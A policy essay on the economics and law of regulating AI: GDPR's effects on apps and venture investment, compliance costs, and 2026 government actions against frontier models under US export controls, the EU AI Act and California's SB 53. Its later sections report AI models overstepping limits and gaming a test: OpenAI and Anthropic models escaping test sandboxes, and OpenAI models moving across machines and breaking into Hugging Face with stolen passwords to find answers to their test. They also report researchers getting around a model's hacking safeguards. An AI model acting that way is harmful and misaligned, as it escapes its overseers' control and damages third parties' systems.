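*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number of available apps fell by about a third between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018, and the rate of new launches fell by 47 percent. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

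Joel Waldfogel, a member of the team, played down the apps that disappeared, because they had few users (Technology Policy Institute's *Joel Waldfogel on Privacy and Innovation*). He was more concerned about the apps developers never launched. Nobody can reliably predict which apps will succeed, so when developers launch fewer, some of the lost apps would have been hits. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the value they get from apps, not counting any privacy benefits.

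Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, attribute most of the app disappearances to Google. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, then began its first large purge of outdated ones. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the privacy law took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store had no comparable drop.

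Because Google purged apps from its store, the number of apps that disappeared is a poor measure of the law's effect. The fall in new apps is better evidence, because Janßen and colleagues found that launches also halved on Apple's store. But the law covers any app that processes Europeans' data, wherever its developer is based, so the researchers had no unaffected apps for comparison. Some of the fall might have happened anyway as the market matured.

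The recent coding data also give a reason to doubt that consumers lost a third of the value. If AI can greatly increase the number of new apps without increasing their total use, losing many apps may do less harm than their number suggests. The comparison is imperfect because apps that developers can now write in an afternoon may be worse than those the law discouraged.

### Investment and the kind of innovation

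The effect on venture capital, which funds young companies, is easier to isolate because researchers can compare Europe with the United States. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) found 17.6 percent fewer deals in the EU after GDPR took effect, relative to the United States, and 39.6 percent less money per deal, according to MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*.

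The journal version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, again found a relative fall in both the number of deals and the amounts raised. The effect was strongest for companies that were newer, relied on data or sold to consumers. It was much weaker between 2016, when the EU passed the law, and 2018, when it took effect. One would expect this pattern if the law was responsible. But some investors may have moved their money to America, in which case the world lost less innovation than Europe did.

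A later study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), addresses the possibility that European technology was falling behind for other reasons. It measures how the funding gap between data-heavy and other industries changed in Europe, then subtracts the change in the same gap in the United States. By this measure, funding rounds with American investors and no EU investors fell by 19.2 percent in Europe's data-heavy industries. That figure covers only one type of foreign funding, but the loss may still matter because American investors also became less likely to lead rounds, and lead investors help evaluate young companies and organise their funding.

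In response to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), established companies mostly changed what they worked on. *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2023) used a survey of German firms from 2011 to 2020 to compare firms whose managers said data protection had affected their innovation with similar firms that reported no effect. The law did not significantly change total innovation, but the share of sales from improved versions of existing products rose by 1.8 percentage points, while the share from radically new products fell by 0.9 points.

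Blind and colleagues suggest that the law made firms reorganise their data, which helped them improve existing products but left fewer resources for inventing new ones. The long-term loss of innovation could be larger than these figures, because the study covers only three years under the law and radical products can take longer to pay off.

### When rules help, and when uncertainty hurts

Some companies benefit from regulation. In ZEW's *How Stricter Data Protection Regulations Impact Innovation in Firms*, 15 percent of German firms in information and telecommunication services said the GDPR had favoured innovation. That was the highest share of any sector, so most firms in every sector did not report this benefit. Rules can also create markets for safety products, as privacy laws did for encryption and compliance software.

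*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that governments do not have to choose between safety and speed. It cites research which found that funding rose by 15 percent for financial start-ups that joined a regulatory sandbox, a scheme for testing new products under a regulator's supervision. A regulator's attention may reassure investors, but a sandbox also relaxes or explains rules, so the finding supports helpful regulation more than strict regulation.

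His Chinese example is closer to frontier AI. Regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months while they completed a compulsory security assessment. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models still shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. China's rules did not stop its industry from closing most of the gap, though it might have done so sooner without them. The delay did hurt Baidu, and it shows that a pre-release review can take much longer than a developer would like.

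Unclear rules cause problems of their own. More than a third of the German app developers complained that they did not know the details of the GDPR. One had removed several small apps partly because of the "uncertain as well as non-transparent legal situation". A business that builds on a frontier model faces a similar risk if officials can withdraw the model without warning, as happened to Anthropic's customers for almost three weeks in June 2026. A published test with a deadline might take up more of a developer's staff time than having no formal rule, but the developer's customers could plan around it.

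### What compliance costs, and who pays

The best-known cost estimates for the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, not frontier models. In 2021 researchers led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up the required quality management system and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, which opposed the draft law, used the same research to predict a total cost to Europe of €31 billion over five years. The Brussels researchers replied that this exaggerated the cost, because most AI systems would not count as high-risk and many companies already did some of the required work. Both estimates cover the law's first draft and predate ChatGPT.

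A fixed cost takes a larger share of revenue from small companies than from large ones. Setting up a €330,000 system would use a third of a year's revenue at a company with sales of €1 million, but only 0.003 percent at one with sales of €10 billion. Blind and colleagues cite research in which small companies exposed to the GDPR saw their revenue fall and their profit fall even more, while large ones did not. They also cite evidence that the market for web technology became more concentrated. Broad AI rules could similarly leave customers dependent on fewer suppliers, which would make failures that affect many customers at once more likely.

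Frontier developers can afford far more. Suppose a state law requires a developer to publish a safety plan, test its models and report serious incidents, and the developer hires 50 people at $400,000 a year each to comply. The total of $20 million a year would be 4 percent of revenue for a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold above which California's 2025 law imposes its strictest duties. It would be about 0.15 percent for OpenAI, whose 2025 revenue was reportedly about $13 billion. The staffing figures are hypothetical, but even five times the cost would be less than 1 percent of OpenAI's revenue.

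Waiting for approval could cost such a company much more than the paperwork does. If a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion in its first month, a one-month delay would cost the developer 50 times the annual cost of those 50 employees. The public would lose less than the developer, because customers could use an older model or a competitor's while they waited.

Many proposals therefore apply only to developers above a certain revenue, or to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. This spares small companies and lets inspectors concentrate on the models most likely to have dangerous new abilities. But a computing threshold soon becomes outdated. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods make models three times more efficient each year. At that rate, after two years a developer could use a ninth of the computing power to match a model that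 was just above the threshold, and so avoid the rules. Lowering the threshold would bring in smaller companies, while a revenue threshold would miss a small company with a dangerous model. Basing the rules on tests of what models can do would address both problems, but it would require testing models from many more developers to find out which ones the rules should cover.

### Medicines, aircraft and nuclear power

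Drug regulation is the obvious precedent for requiring approval of AI systems before release. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects, the United States began requiring proof that new drugs work. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the requirement more than halved the number of new drugs. Critics replied that the decline had begun earlier and also happened in other countries. Kollnig and Binns raise a similar objection to blaming the GDPR for the disappearance of apps.

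The drug approval process only partly suits AI. A drug is a fixed substance tested against a particular disease, while a general model has many uses and its developer may replace it within months. A trial as long as a drug trial would often end after the model was obsolete. The case for approval is stronger for a narrow medical product such as the Swedish screening system, because researchers can measure whether patients benefit, and hospitals are more likely to buy a product that has passed a proper trial.

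Weak oversight can also be expensive for the company being regulated. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, American regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months. But aviation's certification rules would be hard to copy for AI, because they rely on engineering standards that took decades to develop, and AI has no equivalent yet. Some users of AI models also look for ways to make them do something dangerous, which passengers do not do with aircraft. Aviation's practice of investigating every serious accident and sharing the lessons would be easier to copy.

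When requirements for American nuclear plants changed during construction, builders had to redo work while paying interest on their loans. Companies that borrow to build AI data centres could face the same problem if a new rule stopped them from using what they had built. The comparison is weaker for the cost of approval, because each nuclear plant has its own site and construction work to inspect, whereas an AI developer can spread the cost of approving one model across millions of customers.

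### Rules for a few developers and rules for everyone

The GDPR studies are a much better guide to rules for all users of AI than to rules for a few frontier developers. App launches fell after 2018 partly because many small developers decided that another app was not worth the trouble. A company that spends billions of dollars on a model is unlikely to abandon it over $20 million of safety paperwork. The GDPR also restricted the data and advertising that many apps depended on for income, while a developer required to test its model and report incidents can still sell it.

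The German evidence on radical products may apply more widely. Frontier developers have plenty of money but few experienced safety researchers, and a rule that kept those researchers busy with routine paperwork could delay more original work. The rule could also improve safety if it moved people and computing power from capability research to testing, as advocates of pacing want.

A rule that covers only a few developers can affect much of the economy, because so many businesses use their models. If it delayed a release by six months, as China's review did to Baidu, start-ups the rule doesn't cover would also have to wait for the new model. They could keep using older models, so most of today's modest productivity gains would continue. The larger loss would be in research and other work that only the newest models can do.

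Rules for every user would make it more expensive for a small clinic or shop to adopt AI. Shallow adoption is probably one reason AI has added so little to productivity, and such rules could keep adoption shallow even if developers released new models on time.

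## How the United States restricted frontier models in 2026

The United States has no licensing law that requires AI developers to get approval before they release a model. In June 2026 the government nevertheless forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models and persuaded OpenAI to delay the general release of one of its models. Officials forced Anthropic's withdrawal by using export controls, which require a government licence to provide goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. The episode is the clearest test so far of what a government can do about frontier AI without a law written for the purpose.

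### The executive order of 2 June

The White House began work on an executive order after Anthropic announced in April that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking. An early draft gave the government 90 days to review such models before release. President Trump was due to sign a broad version on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) says he had reportedly just had calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Sacks dropped his opposition once officials cut the review to 30 days, according to media reports cited in the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

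Trump signed the shorter version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber-defence agency, CISA, to develop classified tests of how well models can hack. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also gave the same agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Officials would help choose those partners.

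The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that Trump would have needed a law to base such a requirement on, and the order cites none.

The order's 30-day review comes before a model's release to trusted partners, although news reports described it as coming before public release. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long these partners may have exclusive access to a model. It also does not specify what happens if the 30 days run out while officials and the developer still disagree about whether a model is safe, so as written, the developer could release it anyway.

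### The shutdown of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, long before the framework was due. Like the later 5.2 versions, they were the same model with different safeguards. Fable was for the public, and Mythos was for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

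Within days, officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards against hacking, and they feared that foreign military intelligence services would exploit the models. They asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, according to an official cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. On 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, informed Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model.

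Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Lutnick also threatened criminal charges, as PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports. But he gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

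The restriction covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. A US billing address does not show whether the user is American, and an American company may employ foreign programmers. The only sure way to comply was to switch both models off for everyone, including Americans, which Anthropic did within hours. Its older models stayed available.

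More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether rival models had the same abilities, and who would decide when the restricted models could return.

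### How access returned

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable remained unavailable. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models.

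Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) shows that the controls ended on 30 June and that the company restored access on 1 July. The controls lasted 18 days, and customers were without Fable for about 19. Some accounts incorrectly give 30 June as the date public access returned.

Anthropic made concessions in return. It trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. It promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. Trump had made early access voluntary ten days before the shutdown, but Anthropic agreed to it while the government was keeping its best products off the market.

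In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick also reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. Lawyers at Spencer Fane, who represented a customer harmed by the shutdown, note that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

When OpenAI was about to release its new model, GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked it to start with a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

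OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said this process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users including people who defend computer systems. In OpenAI's own tests, the model had not reached the "critical" level of hacking ability.

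On 8 July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The restriction had lasted 12 days and, unlike the one on Anthropic, did not take away access that customers already had. But OpenAI had seen the government shut down a competitor's models two weeks earlier, so its agreement is weak evidence that the process was voluntary.

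### A framework that nobody may read

The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was finished, but it did not publish the document, say how it would test models or give a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not disclose who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

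*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large developers had previewed the framework, while developers of open-source models were largely left out. A company that knows the rules can prepare for them while it trains a model, but one that does not may learn of them only when officials object to the finished product. A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework.

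Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued federal agencies to obtain the government's AI evaluation framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). In September the government handed over 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to produce key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

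There are good reasons to keep the exact hacking tests secret. A developer that knew them could train a model to do badly on them, and a foreign government could learn which weaknesses worry American officials. But the executive order classifies only the tests, so the White House could publish the deadlines, who makes each decision and how to challenge it without revealing the tests.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

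The legal dispute is about what, if anything, leaves the country when a foreigner uses a model on an American server. The user sends a request and gets an answer, but the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, stay on the server. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* describes what crosses the border as access to a capability rather than possession of the technology.

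Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to stop sales of chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the tool familiar but its breadth in this case unprecedented, because the letter covered every foreign national in the world. The rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia.

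Even a correctly targeted letter can restrict only exports. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule fits fairly well when an Anthropic engineer from France works directly with the weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the weights the cleanest basis for a control. But a control on weights would not reach ordinary users, who never receive them, and it could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

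Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat ordinary users' access as a "release" of the technology. In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that potential access to a technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology. The department had also advised that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter of what its customers create with it, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law clearly covered it already.

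The government has two possible replies. One is that access gradually gives the technology away, because foreign laboratories can copy a model from its answers, as Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing. But the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from them. If sharing a program does not count as a release despite that risk, it is hard to see why giving access to a model should count as one because its answers can be used to copy it.

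The other reply is that the models' answers are the export. Users certainly receive the answers, and export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include some hacking tools. Rozenshtein thinks this argument could work for dangerous answers. It would not easily justify a ban on all answers, including help with a tax return, unless Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. Lutnick's letter named the models but did not identify any type of answer.

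Rozenshtein concludes that the government had a plausible legal framework, while the Harvard essay calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain". The control on foreign staff who handle the weights seems easiest to defend, and the control on foreigners using Fable inside the United States seems hardest to defend.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a legal software company that used Anthropic's models, sued the US government in Washington. It asked a judge to cancel the directive, which it said had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

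Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, so no judge has decided whether the shutdown was lawful. This could easily happen again, because the government can lift a control before a court rules on it. Anthropic was better placed to sue than its customers were, but it would have had to sue the department that was deciding when its models could return.

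### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government had other reasons to be hostile to Anthropic. Early in 2026 the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused it of endangering national security and designated it a supply-chain risk, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Hegseth announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the Pentagon.

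In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that the Pentagon had kept trying to work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not suggest a genuine fear of sabotage (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)).

NPR expected the government to fight Lin's ruling, which covered the Pentagon's measures but not the Commerce Department's June shutdown order. Lin wrote that an "empty invocation of national security" did not entitle officials to punish their critics. Her finding still makes the motives for the June order less clear, because the Commerce Department also cited national security and gave Anthropic no details.

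### Emergency action or retaliation

The argument that this was an emergency rests first on the danger the model could have posed. Sacks defended the administration by saying that the flaw could have made the model usable as a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had put its product ahead of safety. An official said the models should stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* suggests that officials may have been trying to make AI safer with the only tool immediately available. Even the Center for American Progress, which strongly criticises the administration, accepts that another government might have done the same.

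An emergency order can be justified without proof that disaster is coming. Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that withdrawing a model costs the economy $1 billion and a major cyberattack would cost $100 billion. The withdrawal is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than one percentage point. But if attackers can get the same help from other models, withdrawing one hardly lowers that chance.

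Anthropic repeated the Amazon tests on weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, and these models found the same software flaws. Every model it tried could also produce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and officials may have had secret evidence of something worse.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When asked who did the analysis, he pointed to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre (S&P Global (2026)). According to Anthropic, researchers at that centre tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought Fable was well protected, though even strong safeguards can have a serious gap.

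Some suspect retaliation because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and because the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. Hegseth celebrated the June letter, writing that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Allies of the administration denied that the dispute played any part.

Retaliation alone does not explain the events well. The White House restricted GPT-5.6 two weeks later, although OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with it, and Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic after 18 days. Anthropic had also reportedly refused a request to pause, while OpenAI agreed to one, which could explain why officials treated Anthropic more harshly. Hostility may still have made officials quicker to threaten criminal penalties. The answers to the House members' questions, especially the results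 of any tests on rival models, would help show whether it did.

### Licensing without rules

Critics with very different politics describe the outcome as a form of licensing. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls it a de facto licensing regime, and the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls it a "licensing system in disguise". Transformer, a publication that favours government oversight of dangerous models, considers it the worst version of licensing because officials acted after the release and without agreed thresholds.

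The executive order does not strictly contradict this. Its disclaimer says only that the order itself authorises no licensing, and Lutnick relied on older export laws. Kessler linked the order to those laws when a congressman asked how the government could get the next laboratory to cooperate. He replied that companies that ignored the order's voluntary path now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to stop their models from spreading.

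In late June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company must do to win approval. The framework may since have answered that question for the companies that have read it. Their customers still cannot tell how likely they are to lose access to a model, so Spencer Fane advises them to write contracts that cover the government suddenly shutting one down and to have a substitute ready.

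The uncertainty also does wider harm. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad. The think tank CEPA points out that the shutdown angered Europeans and hurt people who were using the models to defend computer systems. Neither estimates the damage, and 18 days is too short to show whether customers switched for good.

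### How far the power reaches

In June 2026, the American government stopped a frontier model that the public was already using, with a single letter and in one evening. Until then, it was reasonable to doubt that the government could do this. This is somewhat encouraging for advocates of pacing, because a limit on AI development only works if someone can enforce it.

However, this power depends on who holds the model. Lutnick could get Fable withdrawn because an American company ran it on servers it controlled and chose to obey. He could not have done the same with an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.7. A government that relied on this power would restrain the most cautious American developers more easily than foreign developers or those that publish their weights.

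Besides acting quickly, a regulator needs to weigh the evidence and adjust its limits as the evidence changes. The adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo propose depends on this. In June officials enforced a limit without showing how they had weighed the evidence, and lifting it took 18 days of private negotiation.

### Rasser's proposal for a review agency

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the real failure was the lack of a trusted process. Even if the government's technical case was sound, Rasser writes, officials took one technology company's word over another's. He wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with its own emergency powers, enough money and staff, and safeguards against outside influence. The same process would apply to every developer whose models raise comparable concerns, and allied countries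 would eventually recognise one another's reviews.

The agency could also fit its response to the problem. Under export controls, Lutnick could only leave Fable alone or, in practice, switch it off. The agency could have first tried the Amazon technique on rival models. If Fable proved more dangerous, the agency could have ordered Anthropic to block that one use, or suspended the model for a few days while testers checked the fix.

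One objection is that the companies would capture such an agency, or that whoever held power would turn it against opponents. Rasser replies that capture has already happened without one. In June a private company's untested claim about a competitor's product led to a worldwide shutdown, which he calls the very definition of capture. Amazon was not only a competitor, however, because it is also a major investor in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. Rasser's main point still holds, since outsiders still cannot tell how much checking the government did before it acted.

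His reply shows that the present arrangement is open to capture, but it doesn't show that an agency would be less so. Congress created CISA by law, yet the Brennan Center reports that the administration has since removed a third of its workforce and almost every senior career official. Large companies may also welcome formal rules. Just Security argues that making the order's process mandatory would only entrench the leading developers, because they help design it and smaller competitors would struggle to catch up.

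The Center for American Progress would let the government restrict a model only temporarily. Officials would have to disclose the restriction, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. A right to a quick hearing would have especially helped Legion, whose case ended before a judge could rule. These limits would make an abuse of power easier to detect and reverse, though a hearing would have to be very fast if a dangerous model was already in use.

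Expertise is harder to protect because the people who best understand frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them. The agency would also need enormous computing power for its tests. Anthropic's offer of staff and computing power would help official testers work better, but it would also make them depend on a company they were supposed to judge. Rasser's call for proper funding therefore matters as much for independence as for speed, because an agency that could pay for its own experts and computers would find it easier to say no to a developer.

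## Which instruments governments have

The US government stopped a model in June 2026 by interpreting an old export law broadly. The European Union, China and several American states have AI-specific rules, and governments can also affect AI indirectly through older powers over chips and banks. How much these instruments can do depends partly on what happens to a company that refuses to cooperate and on whether the authority has enough skilled staff to notice a problem.

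### The EU AI Act

The AI Act gives European regulators more power over frontier developers than any US state law provides. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, broadly meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. A developer must notify the Commission when it knows it is building a systemic-risk model, and must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Foreign companies have the same duties if they offer their models in the EU.

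A voluntary code of practice turns these general duties into procedures. Under the code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign at all. Companies that stay out can expect more questions from the Commission, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

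The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can first demand documents, such as records of how a developer tested a model. If the documents are not enough, it can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, withdraw the model from the European market. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules, or refuses to provide information or access, up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

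For OpenAI, 3 percent of its reported 2025 revenue would be about $390 million, which a company that spends billions on each generation of models could afford. Losing its European customers would cost it far more, so the power to withdraw a model is the stronger threat. If a developer offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can also settle the case without a fine by making the offer legally binding and taking no further action.

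The European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where discussions fail. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

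The first real test of the EU AI Act is the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other organisations' systems. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

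*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could begin that month or be delayed until January. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission had taken four months to reach this point, while the US Commerce Department took a model off the market in an evening. The European procedure lets companies respond before they are punished, but it would be too slow to stop an attack already under way.

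The Commission may also lack authority over these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the models escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of whether the Act covers such escapes. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. Its case against OpenAI may be easier because, although one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, some customers were already using the other, GPT-5.6.

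Staffing is another limit. The AI Office has 145 employees, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to Soares. The Commission wants to add 38 more in 2027 if the EU budget allows. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030. Pour Demain and other groups also point out, in an open letter summarised by Uuk, that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. A developer decides how much computing power to report and which test results to send, and a small office can check only some of this information.

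In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed its rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, until August 2028. The amendment left the Commission's powers over frontier developers in place, so for now a company that builds a powerful general model faces closer supervision than an employer who uses it to screen applicants.

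### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law on frontier models. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places its strictest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), these developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The summaries give California some information about unreleased models.

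California law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, equal to about 40 minutes of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows legislators cut the maximum from $10 million. They also narrowed some types of reportable incident to those that cause harm.

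KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI switched off its models' safety filters in July to measure how well the models could hack. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one internal service that connected them to public software libraries. They moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet, and reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. They broke in with stolen passwords and other methods, and Hugging Face stopped them days before OpenAI realised its models were responsible.

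California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this, because nobody was hurt, the damage was not catastrophic, and the law excludes this kind of safety test. OpenAI did notify the EU, according to Euractiv. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law but then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

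State prosecutors can use their general powers to investigate an incident that no AI law covers, but only after they hear about it. California's attorney general opened a formal investigation of the hack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to provide evidence, on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) had issued one in August, although Alabama has no frontier AI law.

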